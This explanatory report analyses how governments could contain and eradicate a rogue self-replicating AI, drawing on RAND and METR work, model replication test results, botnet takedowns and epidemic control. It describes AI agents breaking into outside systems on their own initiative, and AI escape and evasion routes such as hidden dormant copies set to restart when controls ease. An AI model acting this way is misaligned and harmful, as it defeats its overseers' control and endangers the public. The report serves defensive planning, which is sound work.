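A hunter AI would be difficult to keep under control. It might lose to the rogue AI if it had to wait for permission to act, but with complete freedom it could become a second rogue AI. Developers might also build it from the same family of models as its target, in which case it could share the target's fault. Digital vermin would slow down the computers of hospitals and banks as well as the rogue AI, and if they contained a kill switch, the rogue AI might find and use it.

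A hunter would have to delete copies faster than new ones appeared. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses the same comparison to define when a population of agents can persist. The hunter would also need to find copies that were not running, which would show detectable signs much less often.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining the options, for example by sending out hunters first and then shutting down the internet to limit any surviving copies. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first, because hunters work too slowly to stop an emergency. But hunters travel over the same networks as their target, so with the internet off, people would have to install them by hand or reconnect it one section at a time.

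All three options depend on assumptions that are unlikely to hold, so Vermeer puts more hope in preventing such a crisis and in planning for one with other countries. Prior agreements would allow many governments to act locally at the same time, with less damage than a single global measure. The governments would need to know whom to call and what each had promised to do.

### Gruetzemacher's severity classes

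Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, argues that the response should depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control or the emergency is an accident, such as a group of AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow. An AI that resists will adapt, so officials should increase the pressure step by step and keep each measure in place until they know it has worked. Accidents usually stop once the systems are separated, so for these he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash.

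| Class | Against an AI that resists control | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major disruption to infrastructure | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, perhaps disrupt one data center | Automatic off switches; checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shut down groups of data centers, divide or cut networks, disable robots | National emergency shutdowns and controls on computing power |
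| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Switch off electric power and factories | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

The steps target the five kinds of infrastructure, from data centers to electric power, that Gruetzemacher thinks an AI needs to operate globally. An AI might need only some of them to keep running in one region. For instance, cutting the undersea cables could break up a global AI but leave working copies on several continents. Gruetzemacher lists the five roughly from least to most harmful for people to lose, with power last.

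The jump from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. An AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached many, so officials may not get a chance to act while it is in only two or three. The best time to act is the short period after a capable AI escapes but before it has made enough copies to survive losing some.

Gruetzemacher wants officials to use a class of measures once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. This would prevent overreaction, but it works badly against a growing threat. Suppose an AI has caused $1 billion of damage, its footholds and the total damage double every week, and a network shutdown would cost $100 billion. Officials who waited for the damage to reach $100 billion would wait more than six weeks, and then face an AI with 100 times as many footholds. They would do better to compare the cost of the shutdown with the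 damage they expect if they wait, although that forecast would be very uncertain.

In Class 2, switching off the power could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real. He admits that officials may not reach that confidence quickly. Some may therefore reject the measure until they can no longer carry it out.

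Events in 2026 have tested only the lowest class, Class 0. His example of a Class 0 incident, published in May, is an AI in a data center that spreads malware until someone notices and stops it. The July attack was fairly similar, and OpenAI ended it without cutting off any public network or power supply.

Much of the framework concerns preparation. Robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that no software can override. Governments could also store food and medicine, which would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. This might deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

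Some of these ideas draw on more hopeful work at RAND. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation and physics, so security engineers might be able to block its easiest routes to control without outthinking it. One reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, adds that such defenses would also protect against people who used a superintelligence to seize power.

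But they would have to be in place before the crisis, and Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how people would detect a rogue AI, confirm that it was one, or coordinate across borders. RAND's players struggled with all three.

### Dormant copies

A contained AI can come back without having planned to. If operators cut the power to a server, the AI's files stay on its disk, and the server may start the same programs again when the power returns. The weaknesses that let the AI in also remain unless someone has repaired them. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to finish eradicating the AI before they lift containment. He also suggests restarting machines in a restricted mode that allows checks before normal work resumes.

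An AI that expected a shutdown could make eradication much harder. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that governments are relaxing their restrictions. The AI would run very slowly on such devices at first. But until it restarted, people would see no sign of it and would be under great pressure to restore normal life.

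Finding nearly all of the copies may not be enough. The table shows the chance of finding every copy, assuming that searchers are equally likely to find each one and that each find is independent of the others.

| Chance of finding each copy | 10 copies hidden | 100 copies hidden | 1,000 copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
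| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In reality, the chances of finding each copy are linked. A scanner that recognizes the AI's files might find every copy on the machines it checks, but a disguise that fools it on one machine will fool it on all of them. Searchers also have to reach the machines, and the history of malware is better evidence of how many owners never clean theirs.

Dormant copies give the AI another chance, but it may be a poor one. If Crawley and Tanaka are right that agents need a minimum population to grow, a handful of copies might die out after waking. While the copies are dormant, people may repair the weaknesses the AI planned to use, and a copy that wakes after two years may face much better defensive AI. A copy's files are also of little use until it can get enough suitable hardware.

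Governments would have trouble proving to each other that no copies remained. Companies normally train a large model on many machines and save many versions along the way, so copies exist before anyone tries to steal one. Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" in *The Closing Window*. Even a company that had deleted everything might be unable to prove it to a rival state. OpenAI had trouble even keeping track of its own running copies in July 2026. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards.

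### METR's replication analysis and what has changed

METR analyzed self-replicating AI a year before Vermeer's paper, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Authorities would face a population of agents with no single owner to contact. Barnett refers to METR's work when he discusses AIs that can get computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people try to stop them. He writes that shutting down a dangerous one "could prove extraordinarily difficult", though he expects that some self-replicating AIs would do little harm.

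In 2024 no leading model could complete every step of such a process. Air and colleagues have since measured rapid progress in their tests on vulnerable servers. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen, an openly available model, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers.

| Model | Released | Successful copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
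| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Both companies have released stronger models since. A small Qwen model also copied itself in 33% of attempts, using a single data-center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In a separate trial, it spread through three more machines in under three hours, ending with working copies on three continents. So someone who wanted to start such a population would not need to steal a leading company's model.

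Human response looks slow compared with how fast the models copied themselves. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 estimate that Air and colleagues cite. If every copy made another each hour, a single copy would become more than 1,000 in 10 hours. Growth could not continue at that rate for long, because few computers on the internet have suitable chips. The researchers also gave the models the address of each target, which had an easy weakness and none of the usual defenses. They think finding suitable machines to attack would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

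The tests do not establish that an AI would try to replicate unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model attempt replication spontaneously. That finding is less reassuring after the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems on their own initiative, though they never moved their models off OpenAI's machines. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) therefore says that AIs have already broken in and broken out, but that full escape is still hypothetical. In late October, Anthropic warned that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, although *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

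METR has partly shifted its attention to AIs that stay inside the companies that made them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude could start a rogue deployment without getting caught. An AI that succeeded would have good chips without having to search the internet for them, but it would be running on machines that one company could switch off.

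AI models have become better at replicating themselves, while formal safeguards against replication have weakened. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter security, but removed it from that list in its 2026 policy. OpenAI moved it to a category of abilities that don't delay a release. Both companies may still test for it, but a worrying result would no longer automatically require them to act.

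*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single authority can order every copy to stop once copies are running on many owners' machines. Its suggestions for organizations that use agents therefore apply before an agent escapes, and include limits on the number of agents running and their total spending. These limits could stop an agent from renting a stranger's computer, but they wouldn't affect a copy already running there.

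## Removing malware networks: Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI from thousands of strangers' computers. Police and security companies have often tried to remove malware, working against people who wanted to keep it there, and their record is the closest available evidence on how long such a removal would last.

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Caldwell (2014), in *Statement of Leslie R. Caldwell*, told the US Senate that operators use botnets to steal banking passwords, send spam and knock websites offline, and that they often rent access to other criminals. Infected machines get their instructions either from servers the operators control or from other infected machines.

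Defenders can therefore contain a botnet by cutting the infected machines off from its operators, but they can eradicate it only by removing the malware from each machine. To cut the machines off, they often use a sinkhole, a server of their own that infected machines contact instead of the criminals' server. A sinkhole also lets them estimate how many machines are still infected.

| | Conficker | GameOver Zeus | Emotet |
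|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | November 2008 | September 2011 | 2014 |
| Time until coordinated action | About 12 weeks | More than two and a half years | Six to seven years |
| Machines cut off from the operators | Most, though nearly a million received an update in early 2009 | All or nearly all active machines | Police took over the servers that ran the network |
| Machines cleaned | About 37% a year in the median country, after a peak in late 2010 | 31% in about a month | Police sent removal code to about one million after three months |
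| Time until regrowth | Operators abandoned the network | About six weeks | Almost ten months |
| People caught | Several members of a linked fraud ring; the author was still unidentified in 2010 | One leader charged but at large in June 2014 | Two arrests, but the network returned |

### Blocking Conficker's commands

Conficker appeared on November 20, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw that let it spread. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

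Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of these addresses, while defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how the machines generated the list, so defenders could register the addresses first.

The security company FireEye had recently tried this against another botnet, Srizbi. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when the company could no longer afford to continue.

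Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that manage address endings such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, waived its registration fees. China agreed to block the addresses under its ending, .cn, more readily than the group had expected. By February 12, 2009, the group had registered every address on the lists for the next ten days.

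Conficker's author adapted within days. A version that appeared that month could receive updates without contacting an address on the list. The next version chose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 country-code domains, and let infected machines update each other directly. The group had less than three weeks to get all those countries to cooperate before the longer lists took effect on April 1. Most agreed, though a few said their laws prevented it.

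The group missed two addresses in March, mainly through human error, and in all, nearly a million machines moved to the new version. In April someone used these machines to install fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group recorded no further updates from the author up to mid-2010.

Its study relies on interviews with 15 members of the group, nearly all of whom thought they had succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They probably had, but the author's caution may have helped. The Rendon Group observes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity.

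The group also had to keep registering addresses for as long as infected machines remained. Many members were volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and the US government contributed little. Within about a year, some country registries said they would stop blocking the longer lists of addresses. In the simple model of regrowth, people can contain an adversary by acting often enough, which in this case meant every day.

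### The clean-up after six years

Conficker kept spreading even with its commands blocked, because infected machines could infect others without them. In most countries the number of infections rose until around the end of 2010, almost two years after the working group started blocking addresses. The number then fell slowly, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the botnet first appeared, although its operators had long since abandoned it.

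Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report these findings in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. They used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. The same computer can appear under several addresses in a week, so weekly counts would be inflated in countries where internet providers change addresses often. They therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour and divided by the country's number of broadband subscribers. For each country, they fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week.

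In the median country, infections fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, cleaning half of the machines takes about a year and a half, and cleaning 99% of them takes almost ten years.

Asghari and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether national campaigns had helped. Countries including Australia, Germany, Japan and South Korea had set up centers that collected data on infected machines, alerted internet providers and helped customers remove malware. Infections did not fall noticeably faster in these countries than in others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found about half the time (*p* = 0.54).

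The test covered so few campaigns that it could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's center opened only in 2010, and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker had happened before then. A large benefit would probably still have shown up.

One possible explanation is that providers received the data and did little with it because a botnet without operators looked harmless. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Still, both providers had fairly low peak infection rates, and Finland, which has had a system for notifying owners of infected computers since 2005, has kept its rates low for years. Persistent work by providers may therefore help even if a national campaign alone does not.

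Some owners of infected computers seem to have been almost impossible to reach. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect, so people with infected machines replaced them later than average. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation between countries in how widespread infections were, after allowing for how many people used those versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates, which would otherwise have repaired the flaw Conficker exploited and removed the worm.

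Neglected computers also tend to pick up other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15% of the IP addresses in GameOver Zeus's sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when they compared the records day by day. Both shares are high, given how few computers had either infection.

In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested members of the $72 million fraud ring behind the fake antivirus software. The arrests do not establish that police caught whoever wrote Conficker, and they had no visible effect on the number of infected machines, which was already falling.

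### GameOver Zeus and its variant

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords, and its operators used them to transfer money out of victims' accounts. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the malware emerged around September 2011, infected between 500,000 and one million computers, and caused more than $100 million in losses.

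The botnet had no central server that police could seize. Infected machines passed instructions to one another and had other ways to find their operators if that failed. Caldwell describes three layers of command, which the authorities had to attack at once because the machines could otherwise have fallen back on any layer that still worked.

Preparation took much longer than the takeover. Lincoln Daily News reported that Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on May 7, 2014. A US court authorized redirecting the infected machines to substitute servers. Police and security companies from more than ten countries then took control on May 30, a date given by the Shadowserver Foundation, which supplied some of the equipment.

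By July, all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the government's server, according to the Department of Justice. Removing the malware from them took longer, though it was much faster than with Conficker. CRN's *DOJ* gives 200,407 infected machines in early June and 137,863 on July 7, a fall of 31%. Associated Press (2014) reported that a lawyer for the department had told a judge that 350,000 computers were free of the criminals' control, so the published totals probably count different things.

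If the clean-up had continued at this rate, the number of infected machines would have halved in about eight weeks, compared with a year and a half for Conficker. People had more reason to act because GameOver Zeus was stealing money from bank accounts, and officials gave internet providers lists of infected addresses within days. But clean-ups usually slow down, because the easiest machines are cleaned first. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole still recorded close to 1.9 million addresses, though this overstates the number of machines because many change address and are counted more than once.

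The operators did not win back the old network in those first weeks. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that the researchers behind the takedown had been surprised when the operators did not fight back. The operators instead started a new network, and on July 10, about six weeks after the takeover, a modified version of the malware began arriving in spam.

Dell SecureWorks found that this version relied on central servers again instead of direct communication between infected machines. To get started, the operators used two botnets that belonged to other criminals and that the police operation had not removed. One sent their spam, and they ran their servers through the other, which its owners rented out.

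In June 2014, the United States announced that it had charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, as an administrator of GameOver Zeus. He was still at large at the time (Kopytoff, 2014, *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million*).

### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet began as banking malware in 2014. Its operators later used it to break into computers and sell access to other criminals. By January 2021 it ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) reports that investigators spent nearly two years mapping this infrastructure before moving against it on January 26.

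Police in several countries took over Emotet's servers and put their own file on them, which infected machines would download as a routine update. The file cut each machine off from Emotet's operators. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected at some point in the previous ten months, according to the Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

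On April 25, code from the police uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's federal police led this step. The code reached roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. Owners had to do almost nothing, whereas Conficker's clean-up had depended on millions of owners and their antivirus software.

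The operation seems to have worked almost completely for a while. Duncan (2021) writes in *Emotet Returns* that some leftover emails went out in the weeks after the takedown, but that he and his colleagues saw nothing new until November 15.

Emotet came back through TrickBot, another criminal network. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes how TrickBot, which Emotet had often installed on its victims' machines, was now installing Emotet. The police file had deliberately left other malware alone, including anything Emotet had already installed. Removing that malware too would have meant tampering much further with private computers, but leaving it preserved infections of the kind that later brought Emotet back.

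TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. Companies disabled 94% of its core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. In January 2021, Kimberly Goody of the security firm Mandiant had warned that partners such as TrickBot could help rebuild Emotet, according to Computer Weekly.

Other criminals also seem to have wanted Emotet back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed its return largely to Conti, a group that extorts money by locking victims' files. Police had arrested two people in January, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team. Whatever their roles, enough people remained free to restart the business. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* describes rapid growth soon after the return.

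### How regrowth compared with steady doubling

The new GameOver Zeus network has the best data for testing the doubling model, because Arbor Networks ran sinkholes for it twice a week. The counts below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build* and SC Magazine. The last column assumes the network doubled every four days, which closely fits the first week's counts.

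| Date in July 2014 | Infected addresses seen | Expected if doubling every four days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 127 | 127 |
| 18 | 241 | 254 |
| 21 | 429 | 427 |
| 25 | 8,494 | 854 |
| 28 or 29 | 6,173 | 1,400 to 1,700 |

The model's predictions were accurate for a week and then badly wrong. Arbor attributed the jump to a large spam campaign and the later drop to victims cleaning their machines. Growth therefore depended on how much effort the criminals made in a given week, which was hard to predict from past growth.

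The network was still small. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports that Arbor's sinkholes recorded 12,353 addresses over three weeks, about 6% of the number of infected machines in early June. TechCentral.ie reports that the company Bitdefender separately counted 5,907 addresses for this variant and 4,316 for another. Doubling every four days, the network would have matched the old one's June size by late August, but these counts cover too short a period to show whether it did.

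Conficker shows a different weakness in the model, which is that malware runs out of vulnerable machines. On its first night, the number of infected machines probing one research network each hour rose from about 3,000 to 115,000 in 15 hours, doubling about every three hours. At that pace it would have passed a billion within another two days, but five weeks later researchers put the total at 1 to 1.5 million. A late response therefore faces a smaller network than steady doubling would predict. Delay still allows great harm, since GameOver Zeus's operators went on stealing for more than two years.

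The model fits Emotet worst. If one infected machine had survived and the network had doubled every week, it would have reached a million machines in about 20 weeks. Researchers saw nothing new for twice that long, so the remnant was probably not growing. Under the model, that would amount to eradication, with no regrowth. Emotet returned anyway because its software, some of its operators and their criminal partners were all outside the network that police cleaned. Similarly, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in July 2026 after staff erased the old one, because the company restarted the same models.

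A small remnant of a network is also less reassuring than Crawley and Tanaka's idea of a critical population suggests. The new GameOver Zeus network grew from a few hundred machines at most, because its operators could pay other criminals to spread it.

These networks are a biased sample, because police and companies put the most effort into botnets that are unusually large or hard to remove. An operation against an older botnet, Coreflood, went better. The Department of Justice reported that the operation cut the number of infected machines in the United States by nearly 90%, partly because malware that was no longer running could not update itself.

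Botnets as a whole have outlasted every such operation. Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 control servers in the first half of 2026. That was 30% fewer than in the previous six months, but about the same as in early 2024.

### Where an AI would differ

An AI could be much harder to remove than malware because it could plan for itself. When police cut GameOver Zeus's machines off from its operators, the machines kept contacting the substitute server, which sent them no orders. A copy of a capable AI could carry on without orders, notice that something was wrong, and look for another way to reach the other copies. Sinkholes like this one would still help against copies that had to coordinate, but they would not disable each individual copy, as they largely do with malware.

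An AI could also adapt faster than these criminals did. Conficker's author needed days or weeks to respond to each defensive step, and the gang behind GameOver Zeus took six weeks to release a new version. Criminals may also stop because the risk of prison is no longer worth it or because they have made enough money, while an AI that wanted to survive might have no comparable reason to stop.

Botnets came back largely because people outside them still had the software and wanted to use it. An escaped AI with no human helpers would have nobody to restart it once every copy was gone. Investigators could also probably reach its developer, a company that knew how the model worked, whereas Bogachev, the suspect in the GameOver Zeus case, was in Russia.

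The AI's biggest disadvantage is its need for computing power. Conficker used so little of a machine's capacity that it could hide on almost any old Windows computer. The few computers that can run a frontier model are expensive, so their owners are far more likely to notice an unauthorized program than the owner of an old home computer is. The neglected machines that kept Conficker going for six years could do little more for such a model than store its files or relay its messages.

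## Epidemic alarms: SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020

Epidemics are better evidence than botnets of how a whole society behaves once it is alarmed, because botnets rarely frighten anyone outside the security industry. SARS had killed 774 people when governments and health workers stopped it, less than four months after the first global alert. They responded to COVID-19 on a far larger scale, but it killed millions, and the virus still circulates.

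### Two alarms

| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known cases | November 16, 2002, in southern China | December 2019, in Wuhan, central China |
| Delay and concealment | November 2002: China does not warn the World Health Organization (WHO). Until April 20, 2003: officials understate the number of cases in Beijing | January 3, 2020: police reprimand a doctor who had warned colleagues. January 20: officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
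| WHO's alarm | March 12 and 15, 2003: global alerts | January 22, 2020: an emergency committee holds off. January 30: WHO declares an international emergency |
| National measures | From March: isolation of patients, quarantine of their contacts, fever checks | January 23: China closes off Wuhan. Mid-March: most American restrictions begin. March 23: Britain locks down |
| Peak | Around the start of May, with over 200 new cases a day | Repeated waves from 2020 onward |
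| Outcome | July 5, 2003: the last known chain of infection ends, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths | Millions of deaths; the virus still circulates |

Vietnam asked Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, for help with an unfamiliar pneumonia, and on February 28, 2003, he warned WHO that there was probably a new infection, according to Walgate's *On the science of SARS*. By then an infected doctor from the Chinese province of Guangdong had spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, some of whom carried the virus to Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam. WHO issued its first global alert almost four months after the first known patient fell ill.

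WHO sounded the alarm about COVID-19 sooner, within about two months, but many governments did little in response. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reports that an independent panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments had not understood that the emergency declaration was the strongest warning WHO could give. When they did react, many competed for masks and medicines instead of preparing their hospitals. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that the panel thought the need for a full-scale response was clear by the end of January.

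The SARS alert seems to have helped a great deal. In *Disease Outbreak News* (2003), WHO called it a clear dividing line. Before the first alert on March 12, hospital staff in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and mainland China treated patients without protecting themselves, because they did not know about the new disease. Those places had the worst outbreaks. In nearly every place the virus reached after the alerts, staff prevented further infections or kept them to a handful, with Taiwan the main exception.

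The final figures in WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) broadly support this. China, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada had 94% of all cases. But luck also played a part. Eight other countries, including the United States and Britain, had someone fall ill before March 12, but none ended up with more than 27 cases. Most SARS patients infected few people or nobody, while a few infected dozens. In Singapore, five patients accounted for 103 of 206 cases. A country whose first patient happened to infect nobody therefore had time to prepare.

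Taiwan had only 23 probable SARS cases in the first month of its outbreak. In mid-April, a lapse in infection control at a single hospital let the virus spread inside the hospital and then outside it, and Taiwan's outbreak became the third largest in the world. To end it, health authorities had to improve surveillance, tighten hospital procedures and persuade people to check themselves for fever.

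The measures that stopped SARS were mostly centuries old. Health workers isolated patients, then traced and quarantined their contacts. WHO suggested that the thermometer may have been the most important tool. But fever checks work only if people usually develop a fever before they infect others.

### Spread before symptoms

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this requirement into a formula. It uses two numbers:

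- R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune and nobody took precautions.
- θ is the share of those infections that occur before the infected person has symptoms, or that come from people who never develop any.

Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. Each infected person then infects R0 × θ others on average, and the outbreak shrinks only if

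R0 × θ < 1.

Real isolation is imperfect. If it prevents only a fraction ε of the infections that would occur after symptoms, each person infects

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

others, and this number has to be below 1.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that each SARS patient would infect 2 to 4 others without control measures (R0), and that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms or without them (θ). Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, and nobody had confirmed a case of transmission from a person without symptoms. With an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.1, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would reduce the average number of people each patient infects to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Ten patients would then infect about three people, and those three would infect about one.

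COVID-19 could have much the same R0 as SARS and still spread very differently. If θ is 0.45, each patient infects an average of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 others. Ten patients then infect 13 or 14 people, who infect about 18 more, even if health workers make no mistakes.

| Values | R0 | θ | Infections per person with perfect isolation | With 90% effective isolation | With 75% effective isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
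| SARS, typical | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| SARS, pessimistic | 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| COVID-19, lower R0 | 2.4 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| COVID-19, typical | 3 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| COVID-19, more hidden spread | 3 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.33 |

The table also shows that SARS was not easy to stop. If isolation had been only 75% effective, the outbreak would have shrunk very slowly at the typical values and grown at the pessimistic ones. When the last known chain of transmission ended, David Heymann, who led WHO's work on communicable diseases, said the end had come "just in time" because the health systems at every major outbreak site were at the limits of their capacity.

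Delay in getting patients to a hospital has the same effect as hidden spread. If a patient has a fever for two days before reaching a hospital, any infections the patient causes in that time effectively count toward θ, even though the illness was visible. In Hong Kong, delays of at least two days persisted throughout the SARS outbreak. Campaigns that persuaded people to report a fever quickly therefore helped as much as a change in the virus that reduced hidden spread would have.

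Slow growth offers little protection if most of the spread is hidden. Fraser and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of HIV transmission happens before symptoms appear, which takes years. They concluded that contact tracing combined with changes in patients' behavior after symptoms began would have done little to stop the early pandemic.

### How firm the COVID-19 numbers are

The typical value of 3 for R0 is plausible but somewhat high. *The COVID-19 outbreak in Sichuan, China* (2024) estimated 2.4, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 3.7. *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reported a median of 2.6 in large American counties before April 2020. If θ is 0.45, an outbreak with an R0 of 2.4 would still grow slightly under perfect isolation, while one with an R0 of 1.6 would shrink.

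The value of θ is harder to establish. One estimate attributes 70% of transmission to the period before symptoms, well above 0.45, but the response itself can raise such figures. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that when patients reach the hospital faster, they infect fewer people after falling ill, so a larger share of the remaining infections comes from people with few symptoms. A θ measured during a vigorous response will therefore be too high to multiply by an R0 measured before it.

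These uncertainties make 1.35 a rough figure, but the conclusion probably holds, because no health service isolates everyone perfectly on the first day of illness. Tracing contacts can help by finding people before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues found that it could cut transmission up to fourfold further when isolation was more than 90% effective. Early models of COVID-19 gave less encouraging results. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes one in which, with an R0 above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak only if less than 1% of transmission occurred before symptoms. That limit is far stricter than the one given by Fraser and colleagues' formula, which assumes immediate isolation.

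Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), consider hidden transmission a key reason why COVID-19 still circulates and SARS does not. They treat R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb and add other influences, such as how mild the symptoms are, how quickly one infection follows another, and whether the outbreak starts in a city. They also distinguish three goals that people call "control": eliminating a virus from an area, keeping infections from growing, and keeping severe illness at a manageable level. This report counts only the first as eradication, and only within that area.

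Some places eliminated COVID-19 for a time. The Chinese province of Sichuan had 539 confirmed cases. Its epidemic grew for about three weeks, began to shrink three days after the provincial government declared an emergency, and was over in less than two months. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea also pursued elimination, partly by restricting healthy people as well as sick ones. Such restrictions can work even when θ is high, because officials do not need to know who is infected, but they disrupt many more lives.

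Wuhan's closure on January 23 came too late to keep the virus in the city. Science in the Classroom's *Wuhan lockdown* reports that the closure delayed the arrival of COVID-19 in other Chinese cities by about three days. The delay was short, but cities that introduced controls before they had an outbreak reported fewer cases in its first week.

### What a week of delay cost

In 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how the COVID-19 outbreak in the United States would have differed if restrictions had begun earlier. Their model covered 3,142 counties linked by commuting and other travel, and distinguished reported from unreported infections. They adjusted its transmission rates day by day until it matched the cases and deaths reported between February 21 and May 3. They then reran the simulation with the changes in transmission from March 15 onward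 moved one or two weeks earlier.

| Avoided by May 3, 2020 | Measures one week earlier | Measures two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, United States | 601,667 (53%) | 1,041,261 (91%) |
| Deaths, United States | 32,335 (49%) | 59,351 (91%) |
| Deaths, New York metropolitan area | 16,950 (78%) | 21,175 (97%) |

These are the published figures, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*. A preliminary version put the deaths avoided by acting one week earlier at 35,287, with a 95% interval from 28,473 to 41,689. That interval reflects uncertainty within the model but doesn't account for the possibility that earlier restrictions would have worked less well.

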